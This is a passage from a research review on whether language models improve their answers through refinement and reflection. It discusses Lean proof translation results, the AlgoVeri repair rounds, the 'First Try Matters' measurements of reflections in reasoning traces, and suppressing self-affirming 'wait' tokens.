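Zhang and colleagues conclude that refinement works better for more capable models and repeated sampling for less capable ones. GPT-5.4 did better with refinement even though it had fewer attempts in that condition. But it is the only model in the capable group, and it is a general model, while the two small models specialize in Lean. With eight attempts, the small models produced valid proofs far more often than GPT-5.4 did. GPT-5.4 may have benefited from the error messages because it made more Lean mistakes that such messages can help fix.

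The separate scores support that reading. On the competition problems, refinement raised the share of GPT-5.4's translations that passed Lean's check from 49.6% to 57.0%, while all three of the judge's ratings fell slightly. The whole gain came from the part of the task with an outside signal. This is good evidence that revision helps when a model has a reliable checker, but hardly any that a model can judge unaided whether a translation is faithful.

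*AlgoVeri* (2026) found a similar split when models wrote programs along with computer-checked proofs that the programs were correct. A Gemini model kept improving over 15 rounds of repair. For the open model GPT-OSS-120B, repair was not significantly better than fresh attempts using the same amount of compute, and it often lowered the score.

### Reflection inside reasoning models

Reasoning models already do something like unaided revision before they answer. In their long reasoning, they often reach an answer, write a phrase such as "Wait, let me double-check", and then reach an answer again. If this checking improves their answers, it would show that self-critique works without an external loop that prompts the model to revise.

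Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how often reflection changes a model's answer. They collected 3,427 pieces of reasoning from each of eight models on five sets of mathematics problems, and used another model to mark every point where an answer appeared. They treated the text between one answer and the next as a reflection. People who checked a sample agreed with 94% of the marked answers.

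More than 90% of the reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually less than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after the first answer made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points.

The 2% figure makes reflection look less useful than it is. Suppose a model gets 80 of 100 problems right at first and reflects three times on each. If it eventually corrects 3 of its 20 wrong answers, only 1% of the 300 reflections are corrective, but the model has fixed 15% of its wrong answers. Most reflections have nothing to correct because they follow a right answer. Kang and colleagues also started counting at the first complete answer, so they left out any mistakes the model fixed before then.

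The gain in accuracy is a better measure, and it is small but positive for every model. The models received no outside signal, and the gain is measured against each model's own first answer. The tasks were mathematics problems with known answers, so the figures don't measure how often a reasoning model would catch a weak argument in an essay.

Reflection was more useful as training material. Kang and colleagues trained two small models on reasoning that stopped either at the first answer or at the sixth, with the same total number of tokens. Training on the longer examples raised final accuracy by about 4 points more than training on the shorter ones. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 points of that difference, and later corrections accounted for 0.3. Kang and colleagues suggest that the longer examples show the model several ways to solve the same problem.

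Models can skip many of the reflections that only repeat what they have already established. Liu, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models*, noticed that models tend to give the first word of such reflections a lower probability. They blocked the word "wait" when its probability was low and allowed it otherwise. Across five models, this shortened the reasoning by 8% to 19% with almost no loss of accuracy.
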